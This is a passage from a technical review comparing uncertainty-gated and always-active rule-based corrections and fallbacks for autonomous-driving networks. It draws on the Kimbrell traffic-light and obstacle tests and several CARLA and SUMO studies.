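The higher recall in the Dallas results therefore depends much less on the rules' accuracy than the higher precision does. If only 20 of the 28 relabelled frames in Town 1 had been correct, close to the rules' lowest reported accuracy of 70 percent, recall would still have reached 88 percent and accuracy 78 percent, but precision would have dropped to 86 percent.

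### A better network is harder to correct

Shakarian and colleagues also explain why finding errors is usually easier than fixing them. A well-trained network already outputs the class to which it assigns the highest probability. In doubtful cases that class may be wrong unusually often, but the second most probable class is likely to be wrong even more often. Relabelling these cases therefore adds more errors than it removes, unless further information distinguishes between them.

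Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, tested rules on networks that classified GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. The conditions for the rules came from an additional classifier for each class and from a check on whether the speed was above the maximum seen in training. For one network, the rules detected errors with an F-score of 0.98, but overall accuracy with detection and correction stayed at 75.5 percent. For two other networks, accuracy rose only from 75.1 to 76.3 percent and from 74.7 to 76.0 percent.

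The learning algorithm keeps a relabelling condition only if the new label is correct on the available data at a rate higher than the existing precision of that class. Shakarian and colleagues later derived this requirement in terms of probability. The Dallas team could screen its hand-written rules the same way, on recordings it doesn't use for the final test.

The Dallas rules have two advantages over those of Xi and colleagues. There is only one alternative label, and crossing traffic provides information that the light detector did not use. How much that information is worth depends on how bad the detector is. The table repeats the earlier Bayes calculation for frames where the gate is open and the network reports "no red", again assuming that the rules are equally accurate for red and other lights and err independently of the network:

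| "No red" labels that are wrong | Overrides that are right, rules 95% accurate | Overrides that are right, rules 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 98% | 83% |
| 20% | 83% | 37% |
| 5% | 50% | 11% |
| 1% | 16% | 2% |

In the first row, which uses the noisy detector's error rate over all four recordings, even poor rules are right most of the time when they override. If the network's "no red" labels were wrong only 5 percent of the time, overrides by rules that are 95 percent accurate would add as many errors as they removed. With a useful gate, the network's overall error rate could be lower before this happened, because the gate selects frames on which the network is worse than usual. Still, the same rules that helped the noisy detector could make a good one less accurate.

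Leiva and colleagues get their additional information from other networks. They trained six detectors, one each for rain, snow, fog, falling leaves, dust and clear weather, and learned error rules for each detector from its own training data. A program then selects which detectors to use for each class. It keeps as many labels as possible while limiting how often one object receives two conflicting classes, and resolves the remaining conflicts by using the most confident detector's label.

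On 15 test sets with mixed weather, the exact version of this method had an F-score averaging 13.6 percent higher than the best single detector's. In one of the hardest sets, the F-score rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, while a simple majority vote among the six detectors scored 0.05. Combining detectors therefore helped only when the program also had rules about where each one fails. All six detectors have to process the image, which takes more computation than applying a few traffic rules.

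### Animals the network had never seen

In the gated obstacle tests, the network detected none of the unfamiliar animals, so its recall was zero. Its precision was undefined because it made no positive predictions.

| Recording | Accuracy, network → hybrid | Hybrid's precision | Hybrid's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3 | 93.00% → 94.95% | 100% | 28.57% |
| Town 4 | 94.00% → 95.97% | 100% | 33.33% |

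Because animals are rare, the network is right on 93 or 94 percent of frames without ever reporting an animal, so recall is more informative than accuracy.

A recall of 28.57 percent is two sevenths. If each recording had about 100 frames, the hybrid would have found the animal in 2 of the 7 frames that showed it in Town 3, and in 2 of 6 in Town 4. Those counts would give accuracies of 95 and 96 percent, close to the printed values but not equal. No number of frames fits every figure exactly, so the team may have scored the network and the hybrid on slightly different sets of frames or made a small error in the table.

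By these counts, the result rests on four detections in 13 frames. Even if the frames were independent, the true recall could be anywhere from 9 to 61 percent. The frames probably weren't independent, because an animal that crosses in front of a slow car can appear in seven consecutive frames. The tests may have included only one or two animal encounters in each town.

Kimbrell and colleagues blame the misses on the imperfect uncertainty estimate, and write that with a perfect one, the gated rules could be as accurate as always-active rules. This is plausible, since the same kind of estimate was poor at detecting deer in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. But Kimbrell and colleagues compared the two approaches on recordings of stopped vehicles in which other cars always changed lane together.

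Even with the gate open, the rules could not have caught the animal if no such group existed, and an animal that has just stepped onto the road may not have made anyone swerve yet. If this caused some of the misses, a better uncertainty estimate would not fix them. The team could check this by running the rules on every frame of the animal recordings and publishing the recall.

It is also unclear what the rules contributed to the four detections. According to the paper, the gated layer used the uncertainty value to identify animals, and few frames had high epistemic uncertainty. A program that reported an obstacle whenever the gate opened might have found the same animals without checking other cars. As with the traffic lights, the study did not make this comparison.

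The absence of false alarms is more encouraging. The hybrid reported no obstacle in any of the roughly 187 frames without an animal in front of the car. This sample is more than three times as large as the set of non-red frames in the traffic-light tests, although it comes from only two recordings.

Xi and colleagues tested something similar for travel modes by leaving walking and driving out of the training data. Without examples of these classes, the rules could not assign them, but they could still erase wrong labels. This raised accuracy by 6.4 to 8.5 percent. Recognising that a label is wrong is easier than supplying the right one, and detecting that something is in the road may be enough for a car. The Dallas obstacle rule has the same advantage, since it doesn't need a definition of a deer.

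### Does it always improve the result?

Kimbrell and colleagues write that their approach "will still always show an improvement" despite the imperfect gate, because it corrects several objects. Recall and accuracy did improve in all six of their recordings, but precision did not improve in Town 5, where it was already perfect.

The general claim of improvement doesn't follow from the reason given for it. Correcting several objects guarantees higher recall, provided the rules never cancel a correct warning, but it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. If a network made no mistakes on a drive, an override could only make its results worse.

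*Bayesian-Symbolic Integration for Uncertainty-Aware Parking Prediction* (Nezhadettehad, Zaslavsky and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain a counterexample. The team used a network to predict which of five levels of occupancy street parking in central Melbourne would reach. If the network's top probability was below 30 percent, a program of logical rules made the prediction instead. The team extracted these rules from the training data with a decision tree.

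They tested this fallback with clean data and with artificial noise in both the inputs and the labels. They also tried a milder design, in which the rules first rule out implausible levels and the network chooses again from the rest. The rules decide alone only if the network is still unsure. These are the shares of exactly correct predictions:

| Data and time ahead | Network alone | Rules alone | Rules as fallback | Rules narrow the options first |
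|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 0–15 minutes | 51.7% | 47.4% | 53.5% | 57.2% |
| Clean, 15–30 minutes | 49.1% | 44.5% | 50.8% | 54.1% |
| Clean, 30–45 minutes | 48.2% | 42.7% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| Noisy, 0–15 minutes | 50.4% | 41.8% | 49.1% | 52.6% |
| Noisy, 15–30 minutes | 48.1% | 39.1% | 45.5% | 50.3% |
| Noisy, 30–45 minutes | 47.1% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 48.9% |

The fallback predicted slightly better than the network alone on clean data. When the data was noisy, it did worse than the network at all three time ranges, by up to 3.3 points. Nezhadettehad and colleagues nevertheless describe it as enhancing resilience to corrupted data, because it did better than the rules alone. But the comparison with the network alone is the one that determines whether adding rules is worthwhile.

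The network was uncertain about 47 percent of the noisy cases. If the accuracies in the table cover all cases, the rules must have been less accurate than the network on the cases they took over, by about 3 points at the shortest range and about 7 at the longest. However, the paper also says that the baseline network filters out low-confidence predictions, so its accuracy may cover fewer cases than the fallback's, which weakens the comparison.

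Even the small gain with clean data depends on the measure. When predictions one level too high or too low also count as correct, the fallback scored below the network at every time range. At the shortest, it scored 88.6 percent against the network's 89.2. The rules were exactly right slightly more often, but they also missed by two or more levels more often.

The milder design beat the network in every row of the table. It keeps the network's ranking of the remaining levels, so weak rules do less damage than when they replace the prediction. The Dallas traffic-light detector cannot use this design as it stands because it has only two classes, so ruling one out decides the label. If the detector distinguished red, yellow, green and unlit signals, a rule could use crossing traffic to rule out "green" and leave the network to choose among the other three.

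## Is a gate better than running the rules on every frame?

Running the rules on every frame is equivalent to using a gate with its uncertainty threshold set to the minimum. Choosing between the two designs therefore means choosing a threshold, and a fair test compares several thresholds on the same frames.

Raising the threshold keeps the gate shut on some frames. This can save computation, and it stops a wrong rule from spoiling a right label on those frames. It also leaves in place every mistake there that the rules would have corrected. Let *E* be the number of new errors the rules would have made on the frames where the gate is shut, *C* the number of corrections they would have made there, and *N* the number of all frames. Then

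$$
\text{accuracy}_{\text{gated}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{always active}}=\frac{E-C}{N}
$$

The gate improves accuracy only if the rules would cause more errors than they correct on frames where the network is confident. Better accuracy is not enough if a missed red light is worse than a false stop. At the 20-to-1 ratio used earlier, the gate must prevent more than 20 false stops for every red light missed because it did not send the frame to the rules.

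### Eight recordings with the rules always on

Kimbrell and colleagues tested the always-active layer on traffic lights in four CARLA towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each and bad weather in some recordings. They published these rates:

| Recording | Accuracy, network → hybrid | Precision, network → hybrid | Recall, network → hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9% → 85.5% | 65.8% → 93.0% | 14.5% → 99.4% |
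| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3% → 83.9% | 50.0% → 64.0% | 40.9% → 72.7% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24.5% → 66.7% | 67.6% → 88.3% | 5.4% → 66.0% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50.7% → 84.2% | 51.6% → 79.4% | 15.2% → 94.3% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 40.8% → 55.0% | 33.3% → 59.5% | 4.9% → 63.2% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7% → 81.3% | 82.4% → 92.1% | 10.1% → 84.1% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.1% → 40.6% | 67.7% → 70.9% | 7.7% → 20.5% |
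| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 62.7% → 69.3% | 30.4% → 54.1% | 12.0% → 32.4% |

All three measures rose in every recording. As with the gated tests, the rates are exact enough to infer the smallest frame counts that fit them:

| Recording | All frames | Red frames | Red frames found, network → hybrid | False alarms, network → hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 309 | 173 | 25 → 172 | 13 → 13 |
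| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 93 | 22 | 9 → 16 | 9 → 9 |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 601 | 467 | 25 → 308 | 12 → 41 |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 211 | 105 | 16 → 99 | 15 → 25 |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 289 | 163 | 8 → 103 | 16 → 70 |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 171 | 138 | 14 → 116 | 3 → 10 |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 404 | 273 | 21 → 56 | 10 → 23 |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 440 | 142 | 17 → 46 | 39 → 39 |
| Total | 2,518 | 1,483 | 135 → 916 | 117 → 230 |

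These inferred counts reproduce 61 of the 64 published values, including the F-scores. One exception is the hybrid's accuracy in Town 1 with 100 vehicles, which is .8546 in the 2026 paper. The other rates for that recording imply .9547, the value in Kimbrell's 2025 paper, so .8546 is probably a misprint. The other two exceptions are the hybrid's precision and accuracy in Town 2 with 200 vehicles, where the counts give 79.8 and 85.3 percent, slightly above the printed values, but match the printed F-score.

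Over the eight recordings, recall rises from 9 to 62 percent, but false alarms nearly double, from 117 to 230 of the 1,035 frames without a red light (11 to 22 percent). This increase is easy to miss in the published tables because overall precision also improves, from 54 to 80 percent.

The clearest case is Town 3 with 100 vehicles, where the hybrid reports a red light on 70 of the 126 frames that have none, up from 16 for the network alone. Precision still rises from 33 to 60 percent, because the network's own reports of red were so often wrong that even mediocre additions raised the average. If overrides only added reports of red, 95 of the 149 additions were right, or 64 percent. Relabelling "no red" frames at random would have been right 58 percent of the time, so the rules' reading of the traffic in this recording was hardly better than chance.

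Elsewhere they did much better. Over all eight recordings, 781 of 894 additions were right (87 percent), compared with 59 percent for random relabelling.

However, the network was a very weak baseline. It reported red on 9 percent of the frames with a red light and 11 percent of the frames without one, so its output contained almost no useful information about the light. According to the 2025 paper, the weather in the Town 1 recordings was outside the network's training data. These tests therefore show what the rules can add to a detector that has largely stopped working, and in that situation a gate can hardly do better than running the rules on every frame.

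### How much could a gate have improved these results?

The rules added no false alarms in three of the eight recordings, so a gate could only have made the labels worse there, by withholding corrections. In the other five, the rules added 113 false alarms in total, the most any gate could have prevented.

In Town 3 with 100 vehicles, the rules made 95 corrections and 54 new errors. If a gate had let the rules override the network on 80 percent of the frames they corrected and half of those they spoiled, the hybrid would have made 76 corrections and 27 new errors, and its accuracy would have been 58 percent instead of 55. But it would also have missed 19 more reds, which far outweigh the 27 false alarms prevented when a missed red counts 20 times as much as a false alarm.

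Under the same weighting, over all eight recordings, even a gate that prevented all 113 new false alarms would be better than running the rules on every frame only if it lost no more than 5 of the 781 corrections. For a designer who considers both errors equally bad, the gate could lose up to 112 corrections and still be better.

By these counts, a gate with a perfect uncertainty estimate could beat the always-active layer, not just match it as Kimbrell and colleagues suggest. A gate that opened only on the network's mistakes would keep all 781 corrections without adding a false alarm, and accuracy would be 73 percent instead of 68. But such a gate would make the rules unnecessary for traffic lights, because with only two labels, knowing that one is wrong is enough to correct it.

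### The rules already have a gate of their own

Even when the rules are "always active", they apply only on eligible frames. Kimbrell's 2025 paper reports that the rules alone reached 96.3 percent accuracy, 96.6 percent precision and 99.4 percent recall on eligible frames in Town 1 with 100 vehicles. These rates are consistent with 190 eligible frames out of 309, so the rules' own conditions excluded 39 percent of the recording without using any uncertainty value.

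The 190 eligible frames appear to include all 173 with a red light but only 17 of the 136 without one. A program that answered "red" on every eligible frame would have labelled 292 of the 309 frames correctly, or 94.5 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for the hybrid. Most of the improvement in this recording could therefore have come from detecting a junction and a group of cars, regardless of the rules about how the cars moved. The team also ignored the first few frames after a change to green. This may have made eligibility look more informative than it is, by removing frames in which a group was still present but the light was no longer red.

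Checking eligibility takes almost no extra work, so an uncertainty gate would be useful only if it worked better than a gate based on eligibility alone. The paper does not compare the two gates.

### Obstructions on every frame

The always-active obstacle tests used four recordings from Town 3 in which a stopped vehicle blocked traffic. Three had about 20 other vehicles and the fourth had about 10. The hybrid identified the obstruction on every frame in all four recordings. The network alone identified it on 49, 93, 39 and 23 percent of frames, depending on how well the cameras could see it past the traffic.

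Every frame contained an obstruction, so false alarms were impossible, precision was 100 percent for both systems, and accuracy equaled recall. A program that reported an obstacle on every frame, without using cameras or rules, would have matched the hybrid's perfect score. The tests do show that a group of cars changing lanes can reveal a vehicle the cameras cannot see, but they don't measure how often the rule would fire on a clear road, where a gate might help.

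### Two sets of results that do not meet

The traffic-light results don't show that a gate is better, although the gated hybrid recovered 71 percent of the red lights that the network had missed and the always-active one only 58 percent. If overrides only add reports of red, the same layer without a gate would also make every correction that the gated layer makes. The gated layer therefore couldn't recover more red lights on the same frames, so the difference must come from the recordings.

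The always-active tests used Towns 1 to 4 and weather that nearly disabled the detector. The gated tests used Town 5 instead of Town 4, and their artificial noise did much less damage. The obstacles were stopped vehicles in one set of tests and unfamiliar animals in the other.

Kimbrell and colleagues claim efficiency but report no invocation rate or running time for either version. They also did not test the same frames with the gate on and off. Their study shows that each design can improve a weak network, but not which design is better.

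The missing experiment would be cheap. The recordings are fixed, and an override does not change what the cameras see next, so the team could run the network and the rules once on every frame and save five things:

- the true label
- the network's label
- its uncertainty
- the rules' conclusion, if they reach one
- the time each step took

They could use that log to calculate the result of every possible threshold, including the always-active setting. They should choose the threshold on other recordings and report corrections and new errors separately, because accuracy and precision can both rise even as false alarms increase.

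Three further comparisons would show where any benefit comes from. A gate that opens at random, but as often as the uncertainty gate, would test whether uncertainty picks the right frames. A program that outputs "red" whenever the gate opens would test whether the rules contribute anything. A gate based on eligibility alone would test whether the uncertainty estimate contributes anything. A drive in the simulator, where a false stop affects the rest of the drive, would be worthwhile only after these comparisons.

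### Where researchers have made the comparison

Several teams have run this kind of experiment with a slow neural module in place of the rules. The most complete is by Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, who studied a driving model that writes a short text about the scene before it acts. The model can also skip the text and act directly. On 220 CARLA routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark, they measured the share of routes it completed successfully:

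| When the model writes text | Share of frames with text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always | nearly 100% | 66.9% |
| Never | 0% | 69.6% |
| At random | 20% | 70.0% |
| Above a set speed | 30% | 71.8% |
| When a trained gate opens | 21% | 76.2% |

The gated version beat both running the rules on every frame and never running them, by a much larger margin than a random gate that opened about as often. It also cut the average time per frame from 1.4 seconds to 0.55. Gating could help this much because the text often made driving worse. In an analysis of repeated runs, it did so on 23.6 percent of routes and improved driving on 14.5 percent.

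Ling and colleagues used a small trained network as the gate, rather than an uncertainty threshold. They ran the driving model with and without text on about 400 training routes, then trained the gate to recognise, from the model's internal activity, the frames where text had helped. When they replaced it with a gate trained for a different driving model, success fell to 71.6 percent. A gate for the Dallas rules might also need retraining whenever the detector changes.

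Gating can also save computation without giving better results than reasoning every time. *SAGE-Drive* (Rong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner's paths with and without explicit reasoning in 1,497 recorded scenes. Reasoning brought the path closer to the human driver's in 53.5 percent of scenes and moved it further away in the rest. On the test scenes, the average error was 1.528 metres without reasoning and 1.514 metres with it. When a gate limited reasoning to the 35 percent of scenes with the highest predicted benefit, the error was 1.515 metres.

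All of these differences are under two centimetres. Whether reasoning helped was also no more consistent across frames of the same scene than would be expected by chance, so much of the apparent benefit and harm may be noise. *STEER* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark of real recordings, where a model that chose when to reason took 5.1 seconds per sample instead of 6.7 and scored 91.2 instead of 90.8.

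The 2025 system closest to the Dallas gate is *GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues), which combines five specialist driving networks with one generalist. A router picks the specialist for the situation, such as merging or emergency braking. If the router's probabilities are spread too evenly over the five, the generalist drives instead. The team varied the uncertainty threshold from 0, where the generalist always drives, to 1, where it hardly ever does. The driving score, which measures progress along the route with deductions for infractions, was highest at 0.5.

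With that threshold, the system completed 37.7 percent of the 220 Bench2Drive routes, compared with 32.3 percent for the specialists without the generalist, a difference of about 12 routes. The team compared thresholds on the same benchmark it used for the final result, which probably makes the chosen one look slightly better than it is. Still, the system did better when the uncertainty gate used the generalist some of the time than when it used it always or never. The generalist is a trained network that can drive anywhere, whereas the Dallas rules often reach no conclusion.

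### A guard that waits for a broken rule

Most recent systems with explicit rules check every frame. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached five rules to TransFuser v6, a trained network that outputs throttle, brake and steering. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. The resulting guard checks commands just before the car executes them and changes only those that break a rule.

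Each rule sets a limit on one control. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the remaining distance *d* at a braking rate *a*:

$$
v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2ad},\qquad \text{limit}=\frac{v_{\text{stop}}-v}{v_{\text{comfort}}}
$$

Here *v* is the current speed, and *v*<sub>comfort</sub> scales the result to a command between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 10 metres from the stop line, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed is 8.9 metres per second. If *v*<sub>comfort</sub> is 5, the limit is −0.21, so the car must brake with at least about a fifth of full force. If the network outputs a throttle of 0.3, the guard replaces it with −0.21, the nearest allowed command, but it would leave an output of −0.4 unchanged.

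Uncertainty has the opposite effect here to that in the Dallas system. The guard weights the red-light limit by how confident the perception system is that the light is red, so the limit restricts the car less when the system is unsure. If the network misses the light entirely, the rule does not apply. The guard mainly corrects a network that has detected a hazard and drives towards it anyway. But its obstacle rule also brakes for solid objects that the radar detects on the planned path, even if the cameras have not recognised them. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard stopped the car.

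The team used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 pairs of routes. Each pair presents the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. They also ran Bench2Drive, where the network was already very good.

| Routes | Success rate, network → guarded | Driving score, network → guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 70.7% → 81.3% | 79.5 → 80.0 |
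| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% → 92.3% | 90.2 → 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% → 94.8% | 94.5 → 89 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 percent, but the car more often drove too slowly or ran out of time. The team ran only the guarded version itself and took the Fail2Drive scores for the network alone from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so some of the small differences could come from the simulation setup.

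An uncertainty gate might recover the losses on familiar routes by switching the guard off there and on for unfamiliar routes. Compared with the always-active guard, it would gain 1 point of success on each familiar route and lose 10.6 points on each unfamiliar route it failed to recognise. If the two kinds of route were equally common, as in the benchmark, a gate that missed more than about 9 percent of the unfamiliar routes would do worse overall.

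On real roads, unfamiliar hazards are much rarer. If they occurred on only one route in 20, the always-active guard would lower the overall success rate by 0.4 points, and the case for a gate would look far stronger. But waiting too long and hitting a pedestrian count equally as failures in the success rate. A developer who weighs these outcomes by their harm would probably keep the guard always active.

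### A solver that runs ten times a second

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026) use logic to guide the network rather than override it. A language model writes rules for the current scene, and an answer set solver derives one decision from them, such as "keep lane" or "turn left". The system converts the decision into numbers that influence both the network's planned path and the starting speed in a simple physical model of the car. The network then adjusts the path this model produces.

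The solver takes 2.46 milliseconds per frame. In a simulated drive it ran ten times a second, so it used about 2.5 percent of the time available for each decision. An uncertainty gate that skipped it on four frames out of five would save about 2 milliseconds per frame on average. The Dallas rules run on a different logic system, but a gate would probably save little time there too.

The language model is the slow part, taking about a second per call. In the simulated drive, Wei and AbdAlmageed refreshed its rules in the background every 1.5 seconds and kept the previous set if the new one failed a validity check. They saved computation with a timer rather than an uncertainty measure, and the logic stayed active throughout.

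On the nuScenes recordings, the average error of the planned path was 0.49 metres, down from 0.60 for MomAD, the planner the system builds on. The collision rate, the share of future moments at which the planned path overlaps another road user, fell from 0.09 to 0.07 percent. On a harder subset with many turns, it fell from 0.32 to 0.07 percent.

Adding the logic solver without the physical model raised the collision rate from 0.09 to 0.11 percent, as did adding the physical model without the solver. Adding both lowered it to 0.08 percent in that test, so the logic alone doesn't explain the improvement. These differences are close to the variation between training runs, so the improvement on turns is more convincing than the overall one.

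In simulated driving on Bench2Drive, the combined system completed 21.8 percent of routes, against 18.1 percent for MomAD, or about eight more routes out of 220. The results show that logic can be fast enough to run on every frame. But Wei and AbdAlmageed did not test the solver with an uncertainty gate, so their results don't show whether running it on every frame leads to better choices than running it only on selected frames.

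### Changing how strict the rules are

A designer can also keep the rules on and use uncertainty to set how readily they intervene. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) tests this on a simulated racing car. A neural network steers, and a safety filter checks how much clearance the car would have if it braked to a stop. The filter limits how much of that clearance the car can give up in one step, from 8 percent at its strictest to 55 percent at its most permissive. A second network measures how unfamiliar the input is and sets the limit within this range.

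Each version drove 60 laps on normal tracks and 60 on slippery ones, and the filter had no information about the lost grip:

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

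The adjustable filter was as safe as the strict one and slightly faster than the permissive one. Its results on the slippery tracks were partly luck, because the network that measures familiarity cannot detect a loss of grip. The filter became stricter at sharp corners, which were missing from the training tracks and happened to be where grip mattered most. It might have stayed permissive on a slippery but familiar corner.

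The Dallas rules could use uncertainty in the same way. Two crossing cars might be enough to override an uncertain "go" prediction, while overriding a nearly certain one might take five. The rules would still run on every frame, so this would save no computation. Like a gate, it would prevent weak evidence from overriding confident labels, but unlike a gate, it would still let strong evidence override them.

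## Does falling back under uncertainty make driving safer?

The Dallas results do not show whether a car would crash less often, because no car acted on the corrected labels. Finding out would require a closed-loop test, in which the system controls the car.

Higher recall does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, partly because a correction has to come early enough for the car to brake. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, which means it needs 24 metres to stop. At ten frames a second, it records about 43 frames over the last 60 metres, 17 of them within the final 24. The network misses the light on every frame. If the rules correct only the last 17 frames, recall rises from 0 to 40 percent, but the car can no longer stop before the line. Correcting just five frames about 30 metres out raises recall to only 12 percent, but lets the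 car stop in time if it keeps treating the light as red.

Other corrections don't change how the car drives, for example when it is already waiting behind a stopped lorry. Some could do harm. For instance, a label that keeps changing between "red" and "go" would make the car repeatedly brake and release.

Nobody seems to have tested the Dallas rules in closed loop. The closest evidence comes from systems whose fallback takes over a driving decision instead of correcting a label.

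### A truck at a blind junction

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained neural networks to drive a 12-metre truck across a junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The truck had to give way to cars crossing from both sides, and obstacles hid some of the cars until the truck was close. Once a second, each network chose whether to stop, hold its speed or go. It learned by trial and error, with a reward of 10 for crossing and a penalty of 10 for a collision or a near miss.

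For each action, one of their networks predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of a single average. If going usually works but occasionally ends in a crash, the predicted rewards are widely spread. When their variance passes a threshold, a backup rule takes over and stops the truck before the junction. If the truck is too close to stop in time, the network keeps control, because a rule that always braked could leave the truck standing in the path of traffic.

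In one example, an approaching car has slowed behind another that turned off. The network predicts that the slow car will turn too, so it ranks going highest, but the predicted rewards have a variance of 12, or a standard deviation of about 3.5. A threshold of 3 on the standard deviation would therefore stop the truck and prevent the collision, while a threshold of 4 would let the truck go.

The table gives averages over five trained networks in dense traffic, each tested on the same 1,000 crossings. The last column is the added crossing time divided by the number of collisions avoided, both relative to the row above.

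| Threshold (standard deviation) | Collisions | Crossing time | Extra waiting per collision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1.7% | 33.0 s | – |
| 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s | about 1 minute |
| 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s | 25 minutes |
| 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s | 3 hours |

Preventing the first collisions takes few unnecessary stops because the gate first overrides the decisions with the widest spread. Each further tightening stops the truck more often in situations that would have ended well. The 0.0 percent collision rate in the last row comes from 1,000 crossings, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

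The gate partly compensates for the team's choice of reward. In a separate test with sparse traffic, the network without a gate drove through at full speed whenever it saw no car, and collided in 10.8 percent of runs. A version trained to give more weight to bad outcomes slowed down before the blind spot and collided in 0.1 percent of runs, but it took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8.

Both versions predicted the risk of a crash. The first took that risk because a reward loses 5 percent of its value for each second of delay. The extra 8.2 seconds would reduce the reward's value by 34 percent, while a 10.8 percent chance of a collision reduces it by only about 22 percent. A developer could therefore prevent many of these collisions by changing the training, without any fallback.

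In dense traffic, though, the gate did better than cautious training. The most cautious network also reduced collisions to 0.2 percent, but it took 45.0 seconds to cross, compared with 39.2 seconds for the gated one. Developers can adjust the gate after training, whereas they have to train a new network for each level of caution.

Hoel and colleagues tested driving in unfamiliar traffic by raising the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 metres per second, the highest in training, to 25. They used ensembles of ten networks and measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. Without the fallback, collisions increased significantly as the cars got faster. A strict uncertainty threshold kept collisions close to zero, but more runs timed out with the truck still waiting.

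Their full method combines the ensemble with the predicted range of rewards, so it can use both kinds of uncertainty at once. In ordinary dense traffic, a strict threshold on aleatoric uncertainty alone eliminated collisions, and crossings took an average of 71.1 seconds. Moderate thresholds on both kinds also eliminated collisions, and the average fell to 48.9 seconds. This suggests that the two measures detect partly different dangers, and that a designer can get more safety for the same delay by using both.

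These tests favour the fallback in several ways. The truck already has to give way, and the stop line is a safe place to wait. The team also made the crossing cars ignore the truck, to produce more collisions and make the differences between methods clearer. The network receives the exact position and speed of every car that is not hidden, so the results are weak evidence of how a gate would perform when camera images are misread.

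On a motorway, a vehicle cannot fall back to waiting at a stop line. In an earlier study, *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) used hard braking in lane as the fallback for a truck on a simulated three-lane motorway, where faster cars start behind it. The gate rejects each action whose uncertainty is too high and picks the best of the rest, so the truck brakes hard only if no action passes. In situations unlike the training data, this system chose safe actions, while a standard network caused collisions.

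### A fallback that can finish the manoeuvre

A fallback that can only stop the car is bound to trade progress for safety. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) instead fell back on a rule-based planner that can complete the manoeuvre. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on a left turn across traffic at a T-junction without traffic lights. The planner generates seven candidate paths, rejects those that would lead to a collision if the other vehicles moved as predicted, and takes the best one left. If none is left, it brakes.

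Ten networks estimate how well each action will turn out. The learned action replaces the planner's only if it meets three conditions:

- its average estimate is at least as high as that of the planner's action
- a large enough share of the ten networks prefers it
- training has covered both actions in similar situations often enough

Like learning to defer, this gate takes the quality of the fallback into account. The number of training examples adds useful information, because disagreement among the networks alone barely separated a situation with 38 examples from one with none. The variance of their estimates was 0.013 in the first and 0.017 in the second, compared with 0.005 in a situation with 431 examples.

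The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 percent during training. For about the first 120,000 training steps, the network on its own did worse than the planner. The gate protected the car during that period by using the planner more often, then shifted control to the network as it improved.

After training, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of networks that had to prefer the learned action. Raising that share above 40 percent lowered the success rate, and at the strictest setting the fallback planner always drove. A fallback can therefore lower the success rate once the network outperforms it, unless engineers reset the threshold as the network improves.

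The paper states that its system is guaranteed to outperform the planner, but the success rate does not show that the system is safer. The success rate counts a collision and a five-second stop as equal failures, and the training reward is zero for both. The rise to 94.8 percent could have come mainly from fewer collisions or mainly from fewer stops.

A simpler fallback also helped in a newer CARLA study, *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers mainly used uncertainty to decide when a network should get advice during training. In a final test of the trained network, they added a guard that slows the car to a stop when aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of the values on a validation set.

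At junctions without traffic lights, the guard raised the success rate from 73.5 to 76.1 percent, and from 60.7 to 67.2 percent in the densest traffic. Timeouts count as failures here, so the guard must have prevented more failures than it caused by stopping. The success rate varied by about five points between runs, which is more than the first gain of 2.6 points but somewhat less than the 6.5-point gain in the densest traffic, where caution should matter most.

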